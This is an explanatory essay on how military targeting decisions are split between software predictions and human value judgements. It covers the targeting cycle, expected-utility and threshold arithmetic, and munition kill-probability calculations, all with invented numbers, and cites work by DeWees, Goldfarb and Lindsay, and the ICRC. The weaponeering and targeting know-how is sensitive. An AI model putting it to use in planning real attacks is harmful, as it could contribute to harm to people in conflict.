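# Dividing attack decisions between machines and people: predicting outcomes and ranking targets

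## The parts of an attack decision

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or some other means to each target, carry out the attack and assess what it achieved. Each step involves two kinds of judgement, prediction and valuation. A prediction is an estimate, usually expressed as a probability, of what is or will be the case, such as whether a bomb will destroy a bridge or how many people will be in the building next to it. A valuation is a judgement of how much an outcome matters compared with others, such as whether destroying the bridge matters more than destroying the fuel depot behind it. Armed forces now use software for a growing share of this work, and one common proposal is that machines should make the predictions and people the valuations.

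### The targeting cycle

Western armed forces organise targeting as a cycle that repeats throughout an operation. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out six phases, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) sets out six very similar ones. In an invented example, an air force wants to fly supplies into a besieged town, and an enemy surface-to-air missile launcher stands near the route.

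In the first phase, the commander states the objectives, in this case a safe air route to the town, and the limits on how to pursue them. In the second, staff study the enemy's air defences as a system and work out which parts it depends on. They check that their information about each part is correct and that an attack on it would be lawful, then list the targets that pass both checks. In the third, specialists work out which weapon would have the desired effect on each target and how many it would take, a task known as weaponeering, and estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. In the fourth, the commander approves a list of targets in order of priority, which NATO treats as a formal order to attack them, and assigns each one to air, land or naval forces. In the fifth, the unit assigned to attack the launcher plans its mission in detail and flies it. In the sixth, analysts assess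 whether the launcher is out of action and whether the route is any safer, and their findings feed back into the objectives.

The decision to attack is spread across several phases of this cycle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense the six phases to four (setting goals, developing targets and choosing means, executing the mission, and assessing it) and note that a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and describes phases that overlap, run in both directions and sometimes happen at once. Studying an enemy system in phase two can take many months, so it ought to begin in peacetime.

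Attack decisions involve both prediction and valuation throughout. Ekelhof's questions for checking a proposed target include what collateral damage is likely, which is a prediction, and whether the target fits the commander's objectives, which cannot be answered without knowing what the commander wants. A third question, what would follow from not attacking, requires both kinds of judgement. The U.S. Air Force describes targeting as "inherently estimative and anticipatory", and also holds that no target is important merely because it exists. A target matters only to the extent that it enables the adversary to obstruct the objectives. If the supply flights switch to a route on the other side of the town, the launcher loses most of its value as a target, even though the launcher itself has not changed.

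The time available determines how thoroughly staff can do all this. In deliberate targeting, planners usually work 72 to 96 hours ahead. In an air campaign they produce the air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of flying. A headquarters usually works on about five of these orders at once, from one whose results analysts are still assessing to one that consists only of objectives and guidance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets found too late to include in the current order, and staff may have to complete it within minutes. They follow a shorter sequence called "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", also known as the kill chain. For example, a sensor detects a launcher that nobody knew about, and other sensors confirm what it is and exactly where it is, then track it as it drives. Staff choose a means of attack, check the legal limits and the danger to civilians, and get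 approval. A crew then attacks, and someone assesses the result.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting can each be used against buildings or things that move, and the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to reserve one method for each. Planners can prepare an attack on a mobile launcher days in advance and leave the hour open, which makes the launcher what NATO calls an on-call target. A building that was of no interest yesterday may become an urgent target when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. The steps are essentially the same in both kinds of targeting, but the important difference here is when people judge how much each target matters. In dynamic targeting, staff may have only minutes and cannot reconsider the operation's purpose, so they rely on priorities that the commander set earlier. To divert an aircraft from its planned target to a newly found launcher, they must already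 know which of the two matters more.

### Decision support systems

Software is used in this process mostly for decision support, giving people analyses, predictions or recommendations for a decision they must make. In the main report of the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel compares such systems with navigation apps that propose a route and ride-hailing apps that pick which car to send. Military versions map enemy positions, estimate the damage a weapon would do near a target, or propose a whole plan.

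Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between describing, predicting and recommending, and a single system may do any or all of these. The ICRC gives two examples in its remarks on Holland Michel's report. The first system classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The second goes further, giving 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat and naming long-range artillery as the best response.

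In principle, a person still has to act on any of these outputs before anyone is harmed. That separates decision support from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The distinction can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

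The older kind of decision support follows rules that people wrote. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies a formula. It gives the same answer for the same inputs every time, and anyone with the formula can check the result. But someone has to write a rule for everything that matters. Holland Michel cites the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's observation that rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain once they had too many rules.

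Machine learning avoids this by deriving the rule from examples. Developers supply many images that people have labelled "missile" or "not missile", and the training process adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels. The finished model then scores new images by how closely they resemble the examples. It can handle cases for which no one could have written a rule, but it may fail when the battlefield looks different from the training images. Because no person wrote the model's rule, no one can simply read it, and it may be unclear why the model gave a particular answer. Holland Michel adds that a learned system may give different outputs for the same input. Some do, including chatbots that choose their words partly at random, but many trained image classifiers always give the same output for the same image.

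As of mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun judged that using AI to help set the overall goals of targeting was more an aspiration than a reality. They found reported or near-term uses in every later phase, from proposing and prioritising targets to assessing damage.

### Four steps in one choice

A cycle with six phases and several headquarters is too large to analyse at once, so it helps to look at a single choice within it. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021) uses the example of a fighter pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles. The three were U.S. Air Force officers, two of them with doctorates in decision science, and they divided a choice into steps to see which ones software could take over. The steps apply to any choice, whether a person or a machine carries them out.

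The first step is to list the options. The pilot who has found the launcher near the supply route can attack from close range or from far away, where she is safer but more likely to miss. The second step is to list the possible results. There are four, because the launcher and the aircraft can each survive or be destroyed. The third step is to estimate the probability of each result under each option. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a close attack has a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.10 chance of losing the aircraft, and that a distant attack has chances of 0.5 and 0.02. The fourth step is to assign each result a utility, a number that puts different gains and losses on one scale. Let destroying the launcher add V points and losing the aircraft and its crew subtract L points.

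The table below sets out the whole problem. Its middle rows are based on the assumption that the fates of the launcher and the aircraft are independent.

| Result | Worth | Probability, close attack | Probability, distant attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher destroyed, aircraft survives | V | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Launcher destroyed, aircraft lost | V − L | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Launcher survives, aircraft survives | 0 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
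| Launcher survives, aircraft lost | −L | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The expected utility of an option is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results. This is 0.8V − 0.10L for the close attack and 0.5V − 0.02L for the distant attack, so the close attack is better only if 0.3V is greater than 0.08L. In other words, a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of success must be worth more than an 8-percentage-point increase in the risk to the aircraft.

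The independence assumption does not affect the sum as long as the overall chances stay at 0.8 and 0.10, because the worth of each result is just V and L added together. In reality, a launcher that survives may shoot back, so the aircraft is lost more often when the attack fails. The assumption would matter if failing and losing the aircraft together were worse than the two taken separately, for instance because a second crew would then have to go.

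### The same probabilities, a different decision

Let L be 500, the value DeWees and colleagues assign to a fighter jet in their own illustration. If the launcher is worth 100 points, the close attack scores 80 − 50 = 30 and the distant attack 50 − 10 = 40, so the pilot should stay far away. If the launcher is worth 200, the close attack scores 160 − 50 = 110 and the distant one 100 − 10 = 90, so she should go in close. The two attacks score equally when the launcher is worth about 133 points. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the launcher's value changes, perhaps because supply flights that were due next month are now due tonight.

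The calculation is wrong if it leaves out the option of staying away. If staying away scores zero, the distant attack is worth making only if the launcher is worth more than 20 points. Below that, the expected gain of 0.5V is less than even the small expected loss of 0.02L.

A new prediction can also reverse the choice. If the values stay at V = 200 and L = 500 but new intelligence raises the risk to the aircraft in a close attack above 0.14, the distant attack is better again.

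An error in either kind of number can lead the pilot to the wrong choice, but only the probability can be checked against a record of past attacks. If the 0.8 is right, about 80 of every 100 such attacks should destroy the launcher. Whether the launcher is worth 200 points rather than 100 depends on what the commander is trying to achieve and what they are prepared to lose for it.

V also contains a forecast, although it looks like a statement of priorities alone. The air force wants to destroy the launcher so that supplies can reach the town. Suppose that relieving the town is worth 1,000 points and that destroying the launcher raises the chance of relief from 0.5 to 0.7. Then V is 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. If destroying it raises the chance only to 0.6, V is 100, and the pilot should attack from a distance. The commander's aims are the same in both cases, and only the forecast about the supply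 flights differs. Most target values contain such forecasts, because most targets matter for what their loss would lead to.

The sum leaves out a good deal. DeWees and colleagues say a pilot has to weigh the lives of enemy combatants and bystanders, but the example has no term for either. It also treats losing a second aircraft as no worse than losing the first, which is hardly true for an air force that has only three. The expected utility of 110 is an average over many similar attacks, not the result of any single flight, so a sound choice can still end with a dead crew and an intact launcher. The method maximizes whatever the decision-maker claims to value, and DeWees and colleagues note that a choice that is rational in this sense need not be ethical or successful.

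DeWees and colleagues admit that Air Force pilots do not do this arithmetic in the cockpit. But anyone who chooses the close attack over the distant one on these probabilities is acting as if the launcher were worth more than about 27% of the aircraft. Software that displays only the four probabilities is making predictions, but if it displays "attack from long range", it has also applied some ratio of V to L. That ratio may have come from the commander, a programmer or the plans in the software's training data, and the pilot cannot tell which from the recommendation.

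## Arguments over which parts machines should do

DeWees and colleagues propose that machines take the first three steps of a decision, up to estimating the probabilities, with occasional human input. Only people would take the fourth step, putting a value on each result, so that this judgment stays with the commander.

### Probabilities for machines, values for people

DeWees and colleagues made the proposal in response to a debate that they thought offered a false choice. One camp held that algorithms must make life-and-death decisions because people cannot keep pace on an increasingly automated battlefield. The other held that people must make them because an armed force that hands them to machines loses its moral standing. Both camps treat a decision as a single step that either a person or a machine must take. If it has several steps, a force can use machines to speed up some of them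 and keep people responsible for the one that matters morally.

The argument for using machines in the first two steps is that a real operation has far more than two options and four results, and software can search through combinations that planners would never think of. People would still have to supply some starting points and assumptions.

The claim is stronger for the third step. People tend to judge a probability by how easily examples come to mind, when they should start from the base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened. They do even worse with chains of events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.9 chance that an object in a satellite image is a launcher, a 0.8 chance that it will still be there when the aircraft arrives, a 0.9 chance that the weapon will hit it and a 0.9 chance that a hit will destroy it. The chance that the whole attack succeeds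 is the product of these, about 0.58, but people may guess about 0.8 because each number is high. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. The 0.8, for example, has to be the chance that a launcher stays put, which may be quite different from the chance for a parked lorry.

DeWees and colleagues think most people can't combine even two conditional probabilities. They would let people make only small corrections to an estimate when the training data were unrepresentative, without dropping it in favour of intuition. Machines are certainly better at the arithmetic, but a pocket calculator could multiply those four numbers, and the hard part in war is getting them.

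They keep the fourth step for people because it assigns a value to lives, which is an ethical judgement, and ranks military objectives, which commanders and their staffs always argue about. Better forecasts would not settle either matter. A commander who knew for certain that a mission would succeed and that the pilot would die could still be torn over whether to order it.

Commanders could, however, express their priorities as numbers beforehand, and a system could then apply those numbers at machine speed. DeWees and colleagues expect this to let subordinates, and potentially autonomous machines, act in a commander's absence. They also expect it to reflect the commander's wishes better than written rules of engagement do. The commander would put the trade-offs on record, for instance by accepting a 12% chance that a crew will not survive. As long as the trade-offs can be traced to a particular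 decision-maker, that person is responsible for what follows.

This is the most ambitious part of the proposal and probably the weakest. The launcher's 200 points included a forecast about relieving the besieged town. A commander who fixes the figure on Monday also fixes that forecast, and by Wednesday the supply flights may be using another route. Software could recalculate the 200 from the 1,000 points the commander assigned to relieving the town, but then the machine is working out most of the target's value. If it does not recalculate, it attacks based on an outdated figure. In both cases the commander is answering for a choice they never saw, made on facts they did not know. DeWees and colleagues concede that the arrangement will fail if commanders are unaware of the ethical burdens or unwilling to bear them.

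### Cheaper prediction

Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations and former U.S. Navy intelligence officer, reach a similar division by different reasoning. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) starts from the rule that when one good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it. When bread gets cheaper, for example, people want more butter.

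They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. By prediction they mean using available information to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. By judgement they mean deciding what outcomes are worth. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. But a prediction requires data, and it is useless until someone has decided what it matters for, so good data and clear judgement become more valuable. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) warn that both may be less reliably available in war than in commerce.

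They see a precedent in earlier military technology. Machines first took over movement and firing, and later collecting and transmitting information. Each time, the work left for people grew. For example, guided weapons let a smaller force do the work of a larger one but made command more complicated.

According to this theory, whether a machine should do a task depends on the quality of the data and how clearly people can define the judgement. Combining these two factors gives four cases.

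| | Plentiful, reliable data | Sparse or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement is easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgement is difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Software can do nearly all the work of forecasting a depot's demand for lorry tyres, because the depot has years of records and everyone agrees that running out is bad and overstocking is wasteful. An autonomous weapon ordered to destroy missile launchers has an equally clear goal, but if its training images included few camouflaged launchers, it may fire on a fuel lorry or on its own side. The clear goal does not protect against such mistakes, because the weapon will carry out a wrong attack as efficiently as a right one.

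An intelligence staff, by contrast, gets more images and intercepted messages from surveillance than it can read. Software can sort them, but which ones matter depends on the purpose of the operation. When the purpose changes, someone has to notice that the earlier sorting no longer fits. Finally, a government deciding whether to relieve the besieged town or negotiate over it has few comparable cases to learn from and no agreed way to measure success.

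The four cases are more useful for sorting the parts of an attack decision than for sorting whole attacks. The attack on the launcher, for example, falls under more than one. Engineers may have plenty of test data on the weapon but almost none on whether this crew will drive away when it hears an aircraft. The launcher's priority may be obvious on the first night of an air campaign and disputed a month later.

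The theory also implies that commanders can fix values in advance only if they can define precisely when to act. One judgement can then cover thousands of cases, and authority moves towards the top of the organisation. Otherwise, whoever is present must make a fresh judgement for each prediction, and authority moves down. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead directly to one treatment, which a software developer could specify beforehand. Diabetes and depression are harder because the right treatment varies so much from patient to patient. They expect most military operations to resemble these harder cases, but they do not count how many military tasks fall into each group.

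In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Lindsay applied the argument to the American war with Iran. The Washington Post reported that U.S. forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. Lindsay thinks this was possible only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people. Forces that see farther and strike faster also have far more information to process, so the technology does not reduce the need for human judgement.

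That argument is about what an armed force needs, and it doesn't establish how well anyone judged those targets. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That rate alone is not evidence that anyone hurried, because many people work in parallel and may prepare targets long before a war. But judgement can become more valuable without people exercising more of it. A force that receives ten times as many predictions may spend a tenth as much time on each.

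Lindsay also describes how the U.S. military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, within its Maven targeting system. Maven's algorithms identified potential targets, and Claude helped planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. People made the final decisions, but setting priorities is valuation, so by 2026 software was already helping with work that both divisions assign to people.

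### Other places to draw the line

Holland Michel, in the report for the ICRC, is concerned more with whether anyone can define a task mathematically than with whether it is prediction or valuation. Software can measure an object's size, speed and position, with some error. Interpreting those measurements is harder. The number of calls between two phones is a fact, but concluding that their owners belong to the same armed group takes several assumptions, including that nobody else uses the phones. Intent is even harder to establish, because no sensor measures it and an analyst has to infer it from behaviour.

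This test shifts many predictions from machines to people. "This man belongs to al-Qaeda" is a prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, since it fills in a missing fact. But an American system called SKYNET, which analysed phone use and location, rated a well-known journalist as more likely to be a member than many actual members. A reporter who covers an armed group visits the same places and calls the same people as its fighters. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) similarly states that AI performs well when people give it clearly defined goals but does not suit every task.

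Taken literally, the test is too strict, because it would rule out image classifiers that learn from examples what a missile looks like. A more workable test would be whether people can say what a right answer is and later check whether the machine gave it. Recognising a missile passes because someone can eventually inspect the object, but recognising hostile intent often fails, particularly if the attack kills the only person who knew what was intended.

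Other critics doubt that machines can make the predictions at all. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, builds on the work of the American strategist John Boyd, who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the orienting stage, people use their experience, culture and knowledge of the situation to make sense of what they have observed. Johnson argues that machines cannot do this, which is a handicap in war because small causes can have very large effects and the enemy reacts. A model trained on past operations depends on future ones being much like them. Johnson also expects machine prediction and human judgement to become harder to tell apart as commanders come to depend on the machines.

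In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, reaches a similar conclusion from military history. Gallitelli argues that forecasts based on past behaviour cannot show when an adversary will do something unconventional, and cites Ukraine's fierce resistance to the Russian invasion of February 2022 as an example of war's unpredictability. Morale, leadership and cohesion affect the result of a battle, and nobody has found a reliable way to measure them. But the article also cites Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which supports the use of force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates.

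These objections apply much more to campaigns than to single attacks, since an army's morale has little effect on whether a bomb's fuse works. If war is too chaotic for a machine to predict, it may also be too chaotic for a general, and Johnson claims only that human qualities give people "a sporting chance" of clear judgement. CSET, a research centre in Washington, puts the point more carefully in *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026). It argues that a question such as what the enemy will do contains uncertainty that nobody can fully remove, and concludes that users still need human judgement. But that uncertainty limits people as well as machines. To choose between them, one would have to compare whose forecasts are more accurate and whose include an honest statement of uncertainty.

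ATCIS, a South Korean army command system, leaves people to make most of the predictions as well as the value judgments. According to a description by the researchers Yoo, No and Ra, cited by Holland Michel, the system displays the facts of the battlefield. Commanders and their staff use intuition and experience to judge the likelihood of a hostile provocation and to choose "the most effective strike method". The first is a forecast, and the second depends heavily on kill probabilities, so this division of work is close to the reverse of what DeWees and colleagues propose. Yoo and colleagues were writing about an "intelligent" version of the system, which suggests that they saw the reliance on intuition as a gap to fill. The division may therefore not have been a matter of principle.

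Some people, at the other extreme, expect machines to do the valuing as well. They argue mainly that if the enemy's machines choose in seconds, a force that stops to weigh every trade-off will lose. Another argument is that some systems could become better than people at tactical and strategic planning. Holland Michel reports this speculation, which is based on systems that learned by trial and error and found strong, unexpected strategies in the board game Go and the computer game StarCraft.

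Success in games shows how well a machine can pursue a value that someone has given it. The rules of Go define winning, and no player has to decide how many lives a win is worth. A better argument for machine valuation would be that software can learn a commander's values from past choices, just as the pilot's choice of a close attack implied a minimum value for the launcher. The machine would then predict what the commander would say, and if it were nearly always right, it would be hard to say what the commander's own answer added in routine cases. But past choices include hasty mistakes, and the prediction is least reliable in unfamiliar cases, where the commander might have stopped and thought again. The ICRC also holds that the law requires people to make certain judgements themselves, however good the machine is.

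Machines could also end up making most of the value judgments without anyone having argued that they should. Holland Michel describes linked systems in which one tool finds a target, another estimates its importance and a third selects a plan. The person at the end sees a single recommendation and can only approve or reject it.

### Values inside a prediction

All these divisions assume that people can separate a prediction from a valuation. That is harder than it looks in the fighter pilot's table, which puts probabilities and values in different columns, because someone had to decide what the rows were.

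A kill probability is the chance of a defined level of damage, and the definition depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that a bomb has a 0.9 chance of stopping the launcher from firing tonight and a 0.6 chance of wrecking it for good. The right figure to use is 0.9 if the supply flights end tomorrow, and probably 0.6 if they will continue for a month. Software that displays "probability of success" already has a definition of success built in. Holland Michel's example of a measure such a system might use is serious or lethal wounds to people standing up, caused by fragments or debris from the warhead. Even a very accurate prediction of these wounds could be almost no use in judging whether the attack would help to secure an area without harming civilians.

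In Vietnam, the U.S. Defense Department under Robert McNamara used the number of enemy dead to measure progress. Gallitelli writes that units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and that it did not reflect the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. According to a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. Gallitelli presents this as a warning against reducing war to mathematics, but the count was the wrong measure, and even a perfect forecast of it would not have helped.

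Someone must also choose which results to predict. Some American estimates of collateral damage left out secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off explosives stored at the target. Leaving a result out of an expected-utility sum has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Deaths from a secondary explosion would then not affect the sum, however highly a commander values the lives of people nearby.

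This is a particular problem for DeWees and colleagues, because they assign the listing of possible results to machines. They want developers to show that these lists are not biased towards "wanton destruction". But a list can also leave out a result unintentionally, and a commander who works only on the fourth step can assign values only to the results listed. Goldfarb and Lindsay avoid this problem by expecting people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make, which gives people a good deal of work before the machine starts as well as after it finishes.

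### How sure is sure enough

Values also determine how probable something must be before anyone acts on it. Suppose that software has found an object that is a launcher with probability p and a civilian lorry otherwise. Let B be the benefit of attacking if it is a launcher and C the harm of attacking if it is a lorry, both measured against leaving it alone. The expected utility of attacking is pB − (1 − p)C. Leaving the object alone scores zero, so attacking is better only if

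pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 75%, and if it is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99%. The formula also gives the ratio implied by a threshold. An armed force that attacks whenever the probability is above 90% is treating the harm of a wrong attack as nine times the benefit of a right one, though it may never have discussed that ratio.

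B has to include any harm that results if a real launcher survives. If the launcher would shoot down a supply aircraft tonight, B is larger and the threshold is lower. The threshold for the same object in the same image can therefore change from one hour to the next.

The formula compares only attacking now with leaving the object alone, but there is often time to look again. Suppose that B is 100 points and C is 300, so that the threshold is 75%. Suppose also that a drone can determine for certain whether the object is a launcher, but that the delay and risk reduce expected utility by 10 points. Looking first and attacking only if the object is a launcher has an expected utility of 100p − 10. This is better than leaving the object alone when p is above 10%, and better than attacking at once when p is below about 97%. Looking again is therefore the best choice even at 90%, which is above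 the formula's threshold for attacking.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument long before military AI, in his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, concluding that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison requires stronger evidence than concluding that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, not only when they advise on how to use it.

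Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let each user decide what to do with it. This reply is quite strong in the military case, because an analyst updating a map and a pilot about to fire need different levels of certainty about the same object. The label "launcher" cannot suit them both, but if the software reports a probability of 0.8, each can apply their own threshold. Commanders can set these thresholds openly, record their reasons, and adjust the thresholds when the situation changes. This is very close to what DeWees and colleagues want, and it preserves much of their division.

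But it works only if the commander actually controls the threshold. Holland Michel imagines a threat-assessment tool that adjusts its own threshold according to the time of day or how near friendly forces are. Adjusting for the time of day might be pure prediction, if most vehicles that move at night are military, but adjusting for nearby friendly forces is at least partly valuation, because a missed threat does more harm when soldiers are close to it. A linked system may also have several thresholds. If the first tool discards every object that scores below 60%, the commander never sees those objects and cannot decide that one deserved another look.

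People can also raise or lower an open threshold. According to anonymous Israeli intelligence officials, whose account Holland Michel cites, operators adjusted a targeting algorithm early in the Gaza war in 2023 so that it would identify people as members of an armed group on weaker evidence. In the formula, lowering the threshold gave less weight to the harm of wrongly attacking someone, relative to the benefit of attacking a real member.

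A carefully chosen threshold does not help if the probability is wrong. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported on a U.S. Air Force targeting program that was supposed to have a success rate of 90% but actually had one nearer 25%. Holland Michel cites it to show that a system can fail when the data it receives in use differ only slightly from its training data, for example because of a small change in how people collect them. Suppose that these rates were the chance that an object the program flagged was a real target, and let B be 100 and C 300 again. At 90%, each attack appears to be worth 90 − 30 = 60 points. At 25%, it is worth 25 − 225 = −200. The commander's values are the same in both calculations, so stating them openly would not have revealed the error, which could be found only by checking the program's answers against known cases.

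The program is a historical case, so its success rate is weak evidence about current systems. But such figures can still be misread, because a classifier's accuracy in a test is not the probability that a particular object is a target. In an area with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, a classifier that correctly identifies 90% of launchers and 90% of other vehicles will flag 9 launchers and 99 other vehicles. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but only 9 of the 108 flagged vehicles, about 8%, are launchers. A commander who has set a threshold of 90% needs to know whether the screen shows the classifier's accuracy or the probability that the flagged vehicle is a launcher.

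## Predicting what a munition will do

The effect of a weapon on a known object is the prediction in an attack decision best suited to computation. A given amount of explosive produces much the same pressure at a given distance, regardless of when it is used or who is fighting. Engineers can also repeatedly detonate warheads beside the same kind of vehicle and inspect the damage. Predictions about how likely an enemy is to give up can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a campaign.

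If a fuse works in 20 out of 20 tests, its true reliability could still be as low as 86%, because a fuse of that quality would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. An expensive missile may get fewer than 20 full tests, so engineers test its parts separately and use models to combine the results.

The enemy can also affect what a munition does. Jamming can push a satellite-guided bomb off course, and a pilot can turn away from a missile. *PoKER* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025) accounts for such turns by training a kill-probability model on simulated air-to-air missile shots in which the target's reaction varies at random. The result is much easier to predict when the target is stationary, such as a bridge or a parked launcher.

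### From aim point to kill probability

Calculating a kill probability requires four inputs: how far the munition tends to land from its aim point, how far from the explosion it can still do the required damage, how hard the target is, and how often the munition works at all. The numbers below are invented.

Engineers usually express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the munitions fall. Suppose that errors to the left and right follow a bell curve, that errors short and long follow another with the same spread, and that both curves centre on the aim point. The chance of landing within a distance R of the aim point is then

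P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

If R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is one half, which matches the definition of CEP. Suppose a bomb has to land within 10 m of a launcher to destroy it. With a CEP of 5 m, the exponent is (10/5)² = 4, and the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94. With a CEP of 10 m, the chance is 0.50, and with a CEP of 20 m, it is 0.16.

This calculation treats damage as certain within 10 m and impossible beyond it, but in reality the chance of damage falls gradually with distance. Suppose instead that it follows a curve of the same bell shape, from 100% for a direct hit to 50% at 10 m and about 6% at 20 m. The overall chance of damage is then 10² / (10² + CEP²).

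| CEP | Damage stops sharply at 10 m | Damage fades with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 10 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 m | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The two versions agree in the middle row, but they differ by 14 percentage points for the most accurate bomb. A planner who wants a 90% chance of success would send one bomb under the first assumption and two under the second.

In both versions only the ratio of the damage radius to the CEP matters, so halving the CEP helps as much as doubling the radius. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so doubling the damage radius takes about eight times as much explosive. More accurate weapons therefore let air forces use smaller bombs, which do less harm to people nearby.

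The damage radius depends on the bomb and on what planners call the target's hardness. A bomb that wrecks a thin-skinned launcher from 10 m away might have to land within 3 m of a concrete bunker to wreck it. With a CEP of 5 m, the chance of landing that close is 0.22.

The last step is to multiply the probabilities. If the bomb works 95% of the time, lands within 10 m of the launcher 94% of the time when it works, and does the required damage 90% of the time when it lands there, the kill probability is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.80, the fighter pilot's figure for her close attack. If releasing the bomb from farther away raised the CEP to 9 m, the same calculation would give 0.49, close to her figure for the distant attack.

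### Errors that every round shares

If rounds fail independently and each has a kill probability of p, n rounds have a combined kill probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For two rounds with a kill probability of 0.8 each, this is 0.96, because the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. In practice, rounds often share a cause of failure, and the formula does not hold when they do.

A 2002 briefing on the American munitions data, which the defence industry association NDIA published, lists several sources of error. Ballistic error, the scatter from one round to the next, differs for each round, but an error in the target's location is the same for every round sent to those coordinates. A faulty batch of fuses or a jammer near the target can also affect a whole salvo.

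Suppose the coordinates are wrong 20% of the time, and every round misses when they are. When the coordinates are right, each round has a 94% chance of success. One round therefore succeeds 0.8 × 0.94 of the time, or about 75%. A planner who treats two such rounds as independent calculates that at least one will succeed 1 − 0.25² of the time, or about 94%. But both rounds miss whenever the coordinates are wrong, so the actual probability is 0.8 × (1 − 0.06²), or about 80%. Attacks therefore fail about three times as often as the planner expects.

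Firing more rounds hardly helps, because the chance of success cannot exceed 80% while the chance of a wrong location is 20%. Checking the coordinates would help more. If a second source cut the chance of a wrong location to 5%, a single round would succeed 89% of the time.

A failure is also evidence about its cause. In this example, about 25% of first rounds fail, and wrong coordinates account for 20 of those 25 percentage points. A crew that sees the first round fail should therefore be about 81% sure that the location is wrong, and a second round at the same spot has only an 18% chance of success. If the software still displays 94% for the second round, it is showing the weapon's tested performance rather than that round's chance of success.

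### The munitions manuals

American planners get their figures from the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals (JMEMs). The group that produces them dates from 1968, when the Pentagon made it the central source of information on what munitions do. The method behind the manuals is public. *Weaponeering*, a short course from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, teaches the analysis, drawing on a graduate course that Morris Driels gave at the Naval Postgraduate School. Most of the data for particular weapons and targets, however, are restricted.

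The manuals have become a set of software tools. One tool finds a target's coordinates in three dimensions, another calculates kill probabilities, and a third, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool (DCiDE), helps analysts estimate harm to civilians. According to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report on fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), the tools have more than 18,000 user accounts. American forces fired about 3,600 weapons with their help in operations that included the 2025 strikes on Yemen and Iran.

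DOT&E describes three kinds of data in the manuals. Weapon characteristics cover the blast and fragments a munition produces and how reliably it works. Target vulnerability covers how easily those effects damage a particular target. Delivery accuracy covers how close to the aim point the munition lands.

Vulnerability takes the most work. Nobody can test every kind of target from every direction, so engineers start with components. In fiscal 2025 they fired fragments into bundles of wiring to see what it takes to cut them, and in more than 60 other experiments they used cameras to track debris flying off the back of armour. They then work out which combinations of broken components put the whole target out of action. If a launcher needs both its radar cable and its hydraulic pump, and a nearby explosion has a 0.5 chance of cutting the cable and a 0.4 chance of breaking the pump, the launcher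 fails with a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. If it carries a spare pump, that probability falls. This calculation again assumes that the components fail independently, although a single large fragment may destroy several at once.

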